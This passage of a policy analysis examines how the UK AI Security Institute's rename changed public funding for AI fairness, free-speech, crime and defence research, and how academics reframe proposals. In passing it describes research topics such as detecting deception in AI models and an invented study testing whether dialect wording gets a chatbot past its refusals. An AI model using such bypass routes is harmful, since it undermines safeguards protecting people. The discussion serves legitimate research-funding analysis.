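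It was also a very narrow one, with four winners from 75 submissions, a success rate of just over 5%, according to The Open University's *£100k grant for OU’s AI fairness project*. Funding the other 71 at the average winner's amount would have cost about £8 million more, nearly as much as the entire systemic grants fund.

The winners were the Open University, King's College London, the Alan Turing Institute and a company, Coefficient Systems.

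The Open University received £103,911 to study its own software, which predicts how students are doing and alerts their tutors. The team chose two measures of fairness. Statistical parity difference compares how often a model makes a particular prediction for each group. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among people for whom that prediction would be correct. Suppose a model flags 30% of disabled students as likely to struggle, and 20% of other students. The first measure shows a gap of ten points. But if disabled students do struggle more often, the model may be catching 80% of the struggling students in each group, in which case the second measure shows no gap.

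Deciding which of these gaps matters is the kind of judgement Kyle didn't want the institute's scientists to make, but DSIT was paying university researchers to make it. The Open University team found gender and disability bias that varied between course modules. It also held focus groups with tutors, who generally trusted the alerts but checked them against their own judgement, and tried out a student-facing version of the software.

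King's College London worked on the hospital model, CogStack Foresight, which staff were piloting to predict cardiac arrest. On more than 10,000 patient records, it performed worse for people with short medical histories, including younger patients and emergency admissions. Its training data also reflected a history of doctors missing cardiac arrest risk in women. The researchers redesigned the model to handle short records better and connected it to clinical guidelines to counter the gender bias.

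The redesigned model performed consistently across records of different lengths, and clinicians at a workshop agreed with it about 90% of the time. Their agreement is weak evidence that the gender bias was gone, because clinicians may share the habits that put the bias into the data. DSIT gives no figures for women and men from before and after the redesign.

The Turing team tested FinBERT, a language model that rates the mood of financial news, and found no significant difference between its ratings of texts about richer and poorer parts of the world. However, a strongly positive sentence or a large number could change a rating. DSIT still concluded that every project had found some bias, which seems to overstate this result.

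Coefficient asked nine language models to rank near-identical CVs under names that suggested different ethnic groups. It repeated the test 200 times per model for each of four jobs. One model favoured black candidates for a human resources job and Asian candidates for a software job. The institute's 2025 research agenda had no heading for a nearly identical question about hiring software.

No second round appears to have followed. In its December 2025 report, DSIT said the competition had ended in March and did not mention another. Both regulators described their next steps on AI, but neither promised research grants. The organisers had fixed the competition's dates in 2023, so the rename did not close this route, but it did lead Kyle to present a finished competition as a current alternative.

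### Money for AI assurance

Half a year after Kyle's statement, DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) announced a new £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to support AI assurance, the checking and certifying of AI systems. The first round was due to open for applications in spring 2026.

DSIT then committed most of that sum, or an amount nearly as large, to a single organisation. In January 2026 it contracted the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national centre for measurement science, to run a new Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives the value as £10.5 million before VAT for the four years to March 2030. DSIT awarded the contract without a competition, on the grounds that technical reasons left no reasonable alternative supplier.

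NPL called the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund. If the contract comes out of the £11 million, it took about 95% of the money before anyone else could apply. Some of the money may still reach universities. OECD's July summary, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), still described the fund as paying for research, pilot projects and prototypes. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* said guests at an event on 10 November 2026 would learn about "future funding and support opportunities". But no open call appears to have followed the promise of a spring round, and DSIT did not say in the roadmap whether universities could apply.

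The fund's subject matter is another difficulty, because DSIT wanted it to address the risks of "high-capability AI systems", and the contract with NPL has a similar emphasis. Neither the contract notice nor NPL's announcement mentions fairness or bias. In the roadmap, officials mentioned bias audits alongside risk assessments and performance tests as services that assurance firms sell. Their main aim was to help those firms grow, in a market they valued at about £1 billion.

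Fairness is therefore one property of a product that an auditor might check. A researcher could probably propose a better way to measure it, but would find it much harder to propose a study of why welfare software flags some groups for fraud more often, or how being flagged affects them.

Measurement is still an opening for statisticians. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, explains that NPL works on the uncertainty in test results, which is a serious problem in fairness research because samples from minority groups are often small. If a system makes mistakes on 10% of the 50 people from one group in a test, the usual 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. With 5,000 people, it would be less than one point. An auditor who ignores this could accuse a fair system of bias or approve a biased one. One of NPL's scientists also works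 on how the accuracy of police facial recognition varies between demographic groups.

In a call for evidence that closed on 9 October 2026, NPL asked researchers and others which testing problems it should tackle first. Fairness researchers could use this to argue for their subject, but responding brought no funding. The contract also doesn't oblige NPL to share much of the work. It sets a minimum of three "collaborative R&D projects and/or industry engagement events", so NPL could meet this with events alone.

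Another part of the assurance programme comes closer to Kyle's description. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), by the trade association techUK, describes a new consortium that will write a code of ethics for auditors and set out the skills they need. It defines assurance as checking whether systems behave "safely, fairly, and as intended". The consortium's work may well improve how auditors deal with discrimination, but funding academic research is not among its first-year tasks.

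### What UKRI still offered

UKRI's main dedicated programme was Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a network led from the University of Southampton. King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* puts its budget at £31 million over five years. The University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* (2024) reports that RAi UK announced £12 million in May 2024 for projects on health and social care, policing, financial services, productivity and the public's role in designing AI. All of these leave room for fairness research, although the project titles don't show how much of it each team planned.

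These awards continued after the rename. UKRI required the large projects to start by May 2024 and allowed them to run for up to 48 months, so the last should end by about spring 2028. Researchers already on these projects had some security, but newcomers in 2025 could not apply for the same funding.

Newcomers could apply for much less money. In October 2025, RAi UK (2025) offered collaboration grants of up to £50,000 from a total of £200,000, with a deadline in late November. Fairness was an acceptable subject after the rename. When RAi UK announced the awards, it quoted a researcher who feared that AI could worsen pay gaps between men and women. However, the grants paid for travel, accommodation and subsistence, so a team could use one to visit a partner abroad but not to hire someone to collect and analyse pay data.

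No equally large programme appears to have replaced RAi UK's earlier competitions. In a framework published in February 2026, UKRI made "championing responsible and trustworthy AI" one of its six priorities for AI. Fairness research fits that priority, but researchers can apply for funding only once a priority leads to a funding call.

According to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025), UKRI planned to raise its AI spending to almost £400 million a year by 2030, while keeping money for curiosity-driven research roughly flat. Academics choose their own subjects for curiosity-driven grants, so in principle they can still seek funding for fairness research this way, but they have to compete with applicants from many other fields. UKRI will choose which subjects receive the larger increase, so fairness researchers will benefit from it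 only if UKRI includes their subject.

### Nothing set aside for free speech

Free-speech researchers were worse off, because neither of the initiatives Kyle named in his letter was designed for them. An assurance firm could in theory check a chatbot for political slant, but DSIT did not list that among the services it wanted to encourage. UKRI doesn't seem to have a dedicated programme for the subject either. The remaining options are general research grants or a larger project in which speech is a side issue.

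When ministers broke up DSIT in July 2026, they gave online safety, misinformation and disinformation to the culture department, according to the Cabinet Office. Researchers studying how often automated moderators remove lawful posts now have an obvious ministry to approach. But the Cabinet Office described the new responsibility as keeping people safe online and did not mention research grants. Officials with that task may be more interested in harmful posts that moderators miss than in lawful posts they remove.

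### How the sums compare

The next table gives totals for whole programmes, with annual averages only for those that run for several years.

| Programme | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Innovation Challenge | Over £465,000 | One round, projects of up to 11 months | |
| RAi UK | £31 million | Five years | About £6 million |
| Centre for AI Measurement | £10.5 million | Four years | About £2.6 million |
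| The institute's systemic grants, first phase | £4 million | One round, 12-month projects | |
| The institute's Challenge Fund | £5 million | One round | |
| The institute's Alignment Project | £27 million, including partners' money | One round, projects of up to two years | |

The fairness competition was worth about 12% as much as the first phase of the systemic grants and less than 2% as much as the Alignment Project. It was far too small to replace a major funder of fairness research, though the institute had never been one.

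RAi UK has a larger budget than any of the institute's grant programmes, and a later announcement put it at £35 million. Through it, the British state did fund work on the social effects of AI. But RAi UK pays for much more than fairness research, and it had committed a large part of the money before the rename.

Ministers were willing to put new money into research on a social question. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry. One year of that funding is more than 20 times the total for the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

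### Where fairness research belongs

Kyle's division of labour has much to recommend it, although he exaggerated what was on offer. Regulators know the law and can enforce it, and in fairness research the law affects which technical solutions are acceptable. One common way to correct a biased model is to give more weight to data about a disadvantaged group, but DSIT warned that this could count as positive discrimination. A team advised by the equality regulator can find out early whether its solution is likely to be lawful, and the institute doesn't have the expertise to give that advice.

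Most of the knowledge needed also comes from the place where the software is used. The King's researchers needed patient records and clinicians, and the Open University team needed its students and tutors. Even the choice of measure depended on what the software was for. An institute that specialises in testing the most advanced general-purpose models would have added little to either project.

Research councils also offer some protection from politics. Kyle could remove bias from the institute's priorities with one speech, but the Haldane principle would have made it much harder for him to block a fairness project at EPSRC. Fairness researchers who want to work on a controversial subject for ten years may be safer with a funder further from government.

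The case for including fairness in the institute's work rests on its access to AI companies and their models, which a research council can't buy. Kyle told Parliament that the institute's work was rooted in "the strength of our partnerships" with the leading AI companies, and its staff often test models before release. Coefficient could send CVs to language models and record the rankings, but it could not inspect the training data behind a commercial model or warn a developer about a problem before millions of people had the product. DSIT acknowledged in its roadmap that even paid auditors struggle to get such information, partly because companies want to protect commercial secrets.

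Ministers also decided to move the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy, putting it closer to the prime minister than it was in 2025. In the same reorganisation they moved the Office for Equality and Opportunity from the Cabinet Office to the housing ministry, so findings about cyber attacks now have a more direct route to the prime minister than findings about discrimination.

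Individual academics may have lost less from this than it seems. The institute's staff have access to unreleased models, but a grant does not automatically extend that access to a university. Winners of the fairness competition had regular contact with two regulators, which may have been more useful to them than contact with officials who work on national security. RAi UK also has links to government, and its annual report includes a section on its influence on policy (RAi UK, 2025).

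The loss is greatest for research on the newest general-purpose models. Three of the four winning projects in the fairness competition did not need an AI company's cooperation because they used a university's own software, a hospital model or a published language model. But employers, doctors and civil servants increasingly use the same few commercial systems. The institute is the public body best placed to notice before release if one of those systems treats a group unfairly, but its published agenda gives its staff no reason to check for this.

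The assurance programme could narrow this gap. techUK says the institute and NPL together "anchor" the programme's work on innovation and measurement, and one of the institute's deputy directors was on a panel at the centre's launch. If the institute shares its testing methods with NPL, fairness researchers may be able to use them through the centre. They would probably have to present themselves as measurement experts first, and NPL would have to agree that discrimination is worth measuring.

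## Research money tied to crime, defence and intelligence

Ministers set aside bias as a research topic so that the institute could concentrate on crime and national security. The UK government's February 2025 press release named four partners for the institute: the Home Office, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR). It offered universities no money to work with them, though researchers in crime and national security might have expected to gain from the rename.

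### The criminal misuse team

The new team studies how AI changes what criminals can do. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes several abilities that worry its staff. Models can now make realistic audio and video, so a fraudster could impersonate someone even during a live conversation. Models can also plan an attack and search the web for what they need, and AI agents may be able to keep a large fraud going without supervision. Staff also expect criminals to exploit models small enough to run on a phone.

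The team works with the Home Office, law enforcement and national security officials from the start of a study. Together they write threat models, accounts of how an offender might plausibly use AI to harm people in Britain. They look for where an AI model would help an offender more than the ordinary internet or the dark web would. Staff then test AI models, tell developers which requests the models should have refused, and plan to share the results with government partners to help police set priorities.

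The AI Security Institute's research agenda described fairly simple tests, in which staff sent a model each request once, in text, and had another model grade the answer. These tests show whether a model will help with a crime, but not whether its help would make anyone more capable of committing one. To find that out, the institute planned to give models longer tasks and compare their work with that of people who had only internet search.

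Child sexual abuse material was prominent in the press release, but three months later the agenda described it only as an emerging area that staff were exploring. A link to the Home Office probably matters most for this subject, because an ordinary academic can't lawfully generate such images to test whether a model will make them, whereas a fraud researcher can ask a chatbot for a fake bank letter without much difficulty.

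University researchers have skills the team needs. A criminologist could explain which stage of a romance scam takes the most labour, and so where automation would do the most damage. A forensic scientist could work on distinguishing cloned voices from real ones. But the team seems to have sought such people mainly as employees. In July 2025, five months after Kyle announced the team, it was still advertising for someone to lead it, along with a research scientist and a research engineer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025).

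The team does not appear to have awarded a grant or contract to any university. It may have paid academics for advice, since it asks outside experts to play criminals in some tests, but a few days of consultancy would not support a research group. The nearest open competition was the Challenge Fund, which the UK government advertised partly as a way to prevent AI misuse. A computer scientist could apply to develop a better safeguard against fraud. But crime was not one of the fund's four priority areas, so a criminologist who wanted to interview fraudsters would have had to present the project as research on societal resilience.

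### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) brought universities new money, but the rename cannot have caused it. Ministers launched the laboratory on 25 November 2024, at a NATO conference on cyber defence (LASR, 2024), 81 days before Kyle's speech in Munich. *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (Markson, 2024) reports that Pat McFadden, a senior Cabinet Office minister, said the laboratory would assess the impact of AI on national security.

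The list of LASR's founding partners that Sims published in the magazine Security Matters includes the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. Of the four partners in Kyle's press release, only the Home Office was not already linked to the institute through LASR. This supports Hogarth's claim of continuity, at least for the institute's partners.

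The government put in £8.22 million at first, almost as much as the £8.5 million it had promised for the institute's systemic grants. It hoped that industry would add more, and LASR invited companies to become sponsors by the end of March 2025. But the systemic grants were open to any eligible British organisation, while LASR began with a fixed set of partners:

- the University of Oxford, where five departments would support a first group of ten doctoral students
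- Queen's University Belfast, through its centre for cyber security research
- the Alan Turing Institute, which would do its own research and arrange projects at other universities
- Plexal, a company that runs LASR's work with industry

The Oxford places benefited academics in computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics and statistics, the departments named in the University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership*. A separate Oxford centre studies AI supply chains and how well countries prepare for cyber attacks, which leaves some room for social scientists.

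Academics elsewhere had a much less certain way in. In LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*, the Turing invites British universities active in AI security to get in touch, but the invitation has no budget, deadline or published criteria. In March 2026 LASR offered no doctoral places. It listed three calls that year, on AI agents, computing infrastructure and supply chains. Plexal's *LASR opportunity call AI security supply chain* describes at least one LASR call on supply chains that was for small companies, which would spend eight weeks developing a product with sponsorship from Cisco.

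### A defence call that asked about bias

The best funding opportunity for academics in this field also came before the rename. The Alan Turing Institute's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* (2024) invited proposals on AI security as part of a programme the institute ran closely with government agencies. It offered the full economic cost of each project, including overheads, while research councils normally pay 80% of that. The systemic grants closed twelve weeks later.

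| | Turing's AI security call | The institute's systemic grants |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2 September 2024 | 26 November 2024 |
| Money per project | £50,000 to £200,000 | Up to £200,000 |
| Length | Three to six months | 12 months |
| Who could lead | British universities and research institutes | Any eligible British organisation |
| Universities abroad | Not eligible | Could receive up to 30% of a grant |
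| Publication | Needed the programme's approval | Winners had to publicise their findings |

The Turing wanted a theorist to lead each project, and many of its questions were mathematical, such as whether someone could detect an attacker's tampering from a model's behaviour alone, or whether an outsider could reconstruct private training data from a finished model. It also asked for work on safeguards and on tests of models' hacking skills, both of which the AI Security Institute later included in its own agenda.

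More surprisingly, the call also covered bias. One topic was the trade-off between security measures and bias, including how to audit AI systems with equality in mind. Another was the wider balance between security, accuracy and fairness. For example, developers can add random noise to protect the privacy of people in a training set, but the noise may hide the patterns in small groups first, making the model less accurate for them. A researcher could have made that inequality the focus of a project.

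A few fairness researchers could therefore get public money through the call if they could place their work in a defence or national security setting. The call also shows that a funder can use the word "security" and still cover bias. People who secure AI systems for government had treated fairness as something a security measure can damage.

### Who could accept the conditions

The research was not classified, so the Turing did not ask for formal security clearance, which normally requires several years' residence in Britain. It warned that winners might still have to pass the government's baseline check on staff, which covers identity and the right to work, among other things. It set no rule on researchers' nationality, so a Brazilian postdoc at Leeds could take part, but a professor at a university in São Paulo could not apply, even if British.

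LASR also planned to start its foreign collaborations with NATO allies and the other members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An academic of any nationality whose closest collaborators work in China or India would have had little to offer such a programme.

The timetable probably excluded more people than the background check did. The Turing expected to announce the results on 16 September 2024, and a six-month project had to start by 1 October. Universities had to confirm that all the researchers were already on the payroll. This ruled out fairness researchers who wanted to study bias in security measures but needed to hire someone with security expertise.

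The Turing promised not to withhold approval for publication "unreasonably". As with the Alignment Project, any restriction would matter most to junior academics, such as a doctoral student who may need a delayed result for a thesis.

Regular contact with officials also affects the research. The Turing expected winners to meet a technical partner from the programme at the start and end of a project, and to attend monthly progress meetings. This benefits researchers who want a security agency to use a new method, but it would be awkward for anyone asking whether the agency should use AI at all, which was not one of the questions in the call.

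### The Alan Turing Institute's turn to defence

Five months after the rename, Kyle made a similar demand of the Turing, a charity heavily dependent on public money. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand* (2025) reported that he wrote that defence and national security projects "should form a core" of its activities. Employees alleged that he had threatened to withdraw its funding if the institute refused. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported that its leaders had agreed by 15 August 2025.

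The Turing's leaders told Kyle they had a duty to help protect the country "at this time of national need". The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty AI* reports that they set up a working group with government officials and promised closer ties with the security services at board level. They also wanted to keep their work on health and the environment.

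Research on society had no such defender. At a staff meeting that September or later, managers allegedly said that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*. They reportedly suggested that health and environment work might continue with funding from outside government, then told staff that the Turing had to focus on the government's priorities.

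Kyle's push to move the Turing towards defence matters for fairness researchers because the institute had been one of the places where they worked. It won one of the four grants in the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The push also made it harder to believe Kyle's reassurance that other organisations were dealing with bias, since the Turing was one of them.

Some people left the Turing for reasons other than Kyle's letter. Two long-standing professors and the chief technology officer had left in the months before a whistleblowing complaint, according to Holyrood's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*. The complaint accused the leadership of misusing public funds and creating a toxic working environment. Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced in September that she would step down. The Turing was already cutting and reorganising when Kyle intervened, so it might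 have closed some of its social research anyway.

The Turing's new programme also seems closer to its earlier strategy than the quarrel would suggest. *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (Horton, 2025) lists the programme's subjects as defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health. *Alan Turing Institute Appoints New Directors to Tackle Societal Issues* (Carter) lists the earlier strategy's three themes as sustainability, health and national security. The Turing now gives more weight to defence and leaves less room for research outside the three headings.

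In 2026, UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* praised the institute's science but found its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers wanted a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. Their main recommendations did not mention health or the environment. UKRI asked for a plan by September. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress" after some people had called for the Turing to close.

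### Arguments over the shift

Kyle's main argument was that the Turing, as a national institute, should do research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. Defence fits that description well because a single university department can rarely get sensitive data or maintain a relationship with an intelligence agency for ten years, whereas it can study hiring software with its own staff and a modest grant.

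Security research arguably also helps people outside government. A method for detecting a tampered model would be as useful to a hospital as to an army. Victims of AI-enabled fraud and child abuse have at least as strong a claim on public money as people treated unfairly by biased algorithms.

But Kyle's test does not clearly favour defence over research on society. The Ministry of Defence already has its own laboratory, and companies have a strong incentive to sell it AI. Few companies would pay for an independent study of how welfare software treats claimants across the country, and a single university might struggle to get access to enough local authorities. A national institute could do that work too. His argument supports having a strong security programme at the Turing, but it gives little reason to drop digital society.

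The way Kyle made the change is also a problem, because a threat to an institute's whole budget, such as the one alleged here, gives its managers a strong reason to guess which projects ministers would dislike and close those first. The remark about digital society, if managers made it, suggests that they did this. Kyle could still say that he had kept to the Haldane principle, because he had not picked individual projects.

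### New money in 2026

The government announced large sums for security about 20 months after the rename. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the package of 24 October 2026 at around £600 million. Biosecurity, cyber defence and the institute together received £415 million of this, roughly two-thirds. The largest sum for research on a social question was £23 million, to study the economic impact of AI.

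It is unclear how much of this will reach universities. Reuters lists £60 million for AI research and procurement contracts, which could include some academic work. HM Treasury set aside £25 million of the cyber money for a challenge fund to support "UK AI and cyber security innovators", which could include university groups but better describes start-ups. Disease researchers may have the most to gain, because £100 million will go to a new laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats. Ministers want the laboratory to bring together leading experts, but it could hire them away from universities instead of funding them there.

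## How applicants fitted proposals to security language

When a funder changes its priorities, academics can reframe their work by describing their research question in the funder's terms, whether or not the research itself changes. In a thesis that draws on interviews with academics, Grove (2017) argues that universities press academics to win outside money while funders grow more particular about its use. These pressures make reframing very tempting.

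Outsiders can see little of how applicants fitted proposals to security language, because the institute does not publish rejected proposals. For the systemic grants, it released the titles of winning projects and a short summary of themes, but not the applications. Any account of reframing has to rely on the institute's instructions to applicants, project titles and the papers that followed, none of which shows what an academic would have proposed to a funder with no priorities.

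### What applicants learned about scope

The Alignment Project's Q&A document contains the most explicit advice. In it, the AI Security Institute said that data privacy and the security of software and hardware were both in scope "if linked to AI safety and security risks".

Software security proposals could meet this condition easily, because a flaw that lets someone steal or tamper with a model is already a security risk. Privacy researchers would have had to argue for a connection. For example, someone studying how hospitals share patient records with AI companies would have had to connect the records to the danger of AI systems acting against people's interests. Staff did not say how strong the connection had to be. Non-technical work, such as policy studies, had to meet a similar condition.

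Applicants did not always need to use the word "security". Six months after the rename, staff wrote in a published Q&A that projects on new threats or image models were eligible if they were relevant to "AI safety", and they used the same phrase about topics outside the listed priorities. The Q&A has no question about discrimination or unequal treatment, though someone may have asked one, since staff had said they would publish answers only to questions they considered relevant.

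The application form also required applicants to describe their projects largely in the fund's terms. According to the AI Security Institute, they had to pick the priority area closest to their work and could use the problem statement to explain why the problem was relevant to the fund. Relevance was pass-or-fail, so excellent methods could not make up for a weak link to alignment. But staff encouraged anyone who was unsure about the scope to apply and let the institute decide.

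Staff also invited people turned down by the earlier schemes to apply, but many would have had to do more than retitle their proposals, because the systemic grants had excluded work on the models themselves. A team that had proposed to help councils recover from AI failures would have needed a different research question, though a Challenge Fund applicant with a method for detecting deception in AI models might have needed only a few new sentences.

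Applicants were already learning to reframe their proposals before the rename. In 2024 the AI Security Institute, under its old name, gave them a sample problem statement about people who rely on chatbots for medical and legal advice. In it, staff acknowledged that bad advice could have severe consequences for individuals, but then discussed large-scale harms and "cascading risks", in which one failure sets off others. They also argued that the same gaps in knowledge existed across most critical infrastructure. Months before Kyle's speech, an academic who followed this example would have written more about sectors than about patients.

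Elsewhere in the same document, staff asked how "existing power dynamics" shape people's reliance on AI. A fairness researcher could have used that question almost unchanged in a proposal. The 2025 agenda contains no question that a fairness researcher could use as easily.

### How a research sponsor could change a project

Shortlisted applicants to the Alignment Project had three or four weeks to revise their proposals with a research sponsor, whom staff assigned by subject. Sponsors could advise on scope, objectives, methods, risks and budget, and checked the final version before submission.

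A sponsor can change what a project is about without any formal power to do so. Suppose a psychologist wants to find out whether people with less schooling are worse at judging debates between AI systems. The sponsor might suggest measuring the overall error rate instead, because a developer who relies on debate needs to know it. The psychologist would keep the experiment but lose the comparison between groups. She could refuse, but the sponsor works for the lead funder, probably has a good idea of what the panel wants, and would typically join her for monthly calls if she won funding.

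The institute kept sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias", the temptation to champion a proposal they had helped write. Applicants with concerns about their sponsor could email the programme's staff. These rules made the competition fairer but did little to protect an applicant's original research question.

Sponsors probably helped many applicants a great deal. A complexity theorist new to alignment may not know which version of her problem would be useful to someone building an AI system. Without the first and final drafts of the proposals, it is impossible to say how often sponsors gave this kind of help and how often they steered applicants away from a subject.

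### Wording before and after the rename

The titles of the systemic grants are a better test because applicants chose them before the rename. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the 20 winning titles. Seven contain "safe" or "safety", four contain "systemic" or "systemically", and only one contains "security". Some applicants probably took "safety" from the funder's then name and "systemic" from the title of its programme, although engineers use both words anyway.

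The exception is the Alan Turing Institute's project, "AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents: mitigating the risk of public disorder". Its security language predates the rename, although in April 2025 the title could have looked like disinformation research reworded to suit the new name. The team came from a research centre that specialises in security and had long written in these terms. The AI Security Institute's 2024 list of example topics had linked to an earlier publication by the centre on AI-enabled influence operations as a threat to the British general election. After the rename, the team was still writing about "information threats", so its vocabulary had hardly changed.

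The Southampton team that studied photographs instead chose broader wording that was no closer to security. Its 2024 title referred to assessing "privacy risks", while the title of its August 2025 paper refers to "societal risks". The team already had its money by then and had little reason to please the funder.

The institute changed its own wording more than these winners did. An Oxford project is titled "The Safety of Operating Systems AI Agents", and one at Leeds is meant to explore "safety and governance" in telecoms. After the rename, staff announced both under the heading "Securing AI infrastructure" and presented the whole programme as a way to increase "societal resilience", by then a priority of the Challenge Fund. Counting words in the announcement would therefore overstate how far the projects turned to security.

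Proposals from after February 2025 are harder to judge. In its press release for the Challenge Fund, the UK government linked the money to the institute's "renewed security focus", and staff rewrote the priorities partway through the competition. The fund's grant for research on critical infrastructure has a title ending in "Societal Resilience", one of the priorities. The resulting paper's title begins "From Frontier to Shadow AI", which puts more emphasis on what employees do with AI tools. The difference is consistent with reframing, but the researchers may have been interested in resilience all along. Settling the question would require two proposals for similar work by the same team, one from before the rename and one from after.

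### An invented example

In an invented example, a linguist, a doctor and a computer scientist want to know whether a popular chatbot gives worse health advice to speakers of some British dialects. They describe 1,000 medical emergencies in standard English, and dialect speakers rewrite each description in their own words. Doctors who don't know which version the chatbot received then judge whether it told the person to get urgent help. Suppose it did for 95% of the standard English descriptions and 85% of the dialect ones.

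In a fairness proposal, the ten-point gap is the main result. The team would look for causes, such as too little dialect in the training data, and test ways to close the gap. A lawyer could advise on whether the gap is unlawful. The Equality Act 2010 does not protect dialect as such, but dialect is often linked to ethnic or national origin. A practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage can be indirect discrimination unless the provider can justify it. Dialect speakers would also help define bad advice, since they know which replies people are likely to misread.

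The next table fits the project to three of the institute's headings.

| Heading | New main question | What survives | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal resilience | How many emergencies would the chatbot miss if millions of people relied on it? | The test cases and the doctors' ratings | The legal standard, and perhaps the gap as the main result |
| Human influence | Do people follow the chatbot's bad advice, and does it harm them? | The test cases, as material for an experiment with volunteers | The search for causes in the training data |
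| Safeguards | Can people get forbidden help by writing in dialect? | The method of comparing two wordings of one request | The health advice and most of the original data |

Societal resilience is the closest fit, because the agenda covers unreliable outputs that endanger health. A sympathetic reviewer might have let the team keep the inequality as its main question, but the new purpose could still change the remedy. If one user in ten writes in dialect, and emergencies are equally common in both groups, the chatbot catches 94% of emergencies overall. Closing the gap would raise that to 95%. Improving only standard English performance, from 95% to 97%, would raise it to 95.8%. A team that wanted to miss as few emergencies as possible would choose the second option, which widens the gap from 10 to 12 points.

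Under human influence, the team would have to recruit people and watch what they do with the advice. Dialect speakers might trust the chatbot less and ignore it more often. Its mistakes would then harm them less, and the experiment could show equal outcomes even though the chatbot gave them worse advice.

The safeguards version changes the project most. The team would replace the emergencies with requests the chatbot ought to refuse, such as how to forge a prescription, and check whether it refuses in standard English but complies in dialect. Dialect speakers, whom the original project treated as people getting a poor service, now appear as a way round the defences. The obvious remedy is to train the chatbot to be stricter with requests in dialect, but that could also make it refuse more of their harmless health questions. A careful team would count those wrongful refusals, which could preserve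 part of its original question.

None of the three versions needs the lawyer. The Alignment Project allowed individual consultants as collaborators, so a university could have kept dialect speakers as partners and paid them. But a team with 500 words to explain its problem and approach might well have left them out, because their involvement would do little to show the project's relevance to AI safety.

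### How scientists respond to targeted money

The dialect team would probably rather change its wording than its subject. Research on other funders suggests that most scientists feel the same way.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to change what biomedical scientists work on. The US National Institutes of Health accepts proposals on almost any medical subject but also issues calls that set money aside for particular topics. Myers measured how similar each call's topic was to a scientist's earlier publications, then examined how that similarity and the money on offer affected who applied.

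Myers measured closeness with a method that the National Library of Medicine uses to compare documents. Each topic in a document gets a weight of λ × √(1/f), where λ increases with how often the topic comes up in that document and f is how common the topic is across all documents. To get the similarity of two documents, the method multiplies their weights for each topic and adds up the results. Two papers therefore score as much more similar if they both discuss the same rare virus often than if they both mention cells.

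The similarity of a project to a scientist's past work mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers's main estimate is that a scientist would want about four times the expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from past work. One standard deviation is a smaller change than it sounds. In his example, even the more distant options for a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys include a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses.

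If fairness researchers were equally reluctant, a £200,000 grant would rarely persuade one to take up a distant subject. Rewording a proposal takes almost no effort by comparison. But the estimate may overstate their reluctance. A single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000, whereas the dialect team needs little more than computers and people's time. NIH staff also use targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, so scientists may already have disliked some of the topics.

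According to Myers, Congress often asks the NIH for research on a particular disease, but staff tend to issue broader calls. After Congress asked for work on Zika, for example, NIH staff included it in a call on a range of dangerous pathogens. Officials at the institute could in principle have diluted Kyle's instructions in the same way.

The best British evidence is Madsen and Nielsen's *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* (2024). They studied 10,475 grant holders in physics, engineering and bioscience, and matched those whose funder had chosen the theme with similar grant holders who had chosen their own. Those with thematic grants changed their research more, but both groups tended to return to their old interests when their grants ended. Madsen and Nielsen identified topics from citation patterns, so a change of vocabulary alone would probably not have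 produced this result.

Other findings suggest that funders change how research is described more easily than they change the research itself. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares European and American health programmes and finds that strategic priorities had a clearer effect on the funded projects than on the resulting papers. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), found no clear evidence that targeted grants in Norway and Switzerland changed researchers' work more than open grants did. Papers that credited a targeted grant did have a more distinctive focus, but the same researchers' other work changed less.

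Physicists have complained about the practice themselves. *Snowmass '21 Community Engagement Frontier 6* (2022), a paper on lobbying Congress for particle physics, describes how existing researchers captured money from an American nanotechnology programme launched in 2000. It warns of scientists "rephrasing their existing programs to capture new funding". It proposes matching every new targeted dollar with an untargeted one, so that people with good ideas outside the priorities don't need to pretend their work fits them.

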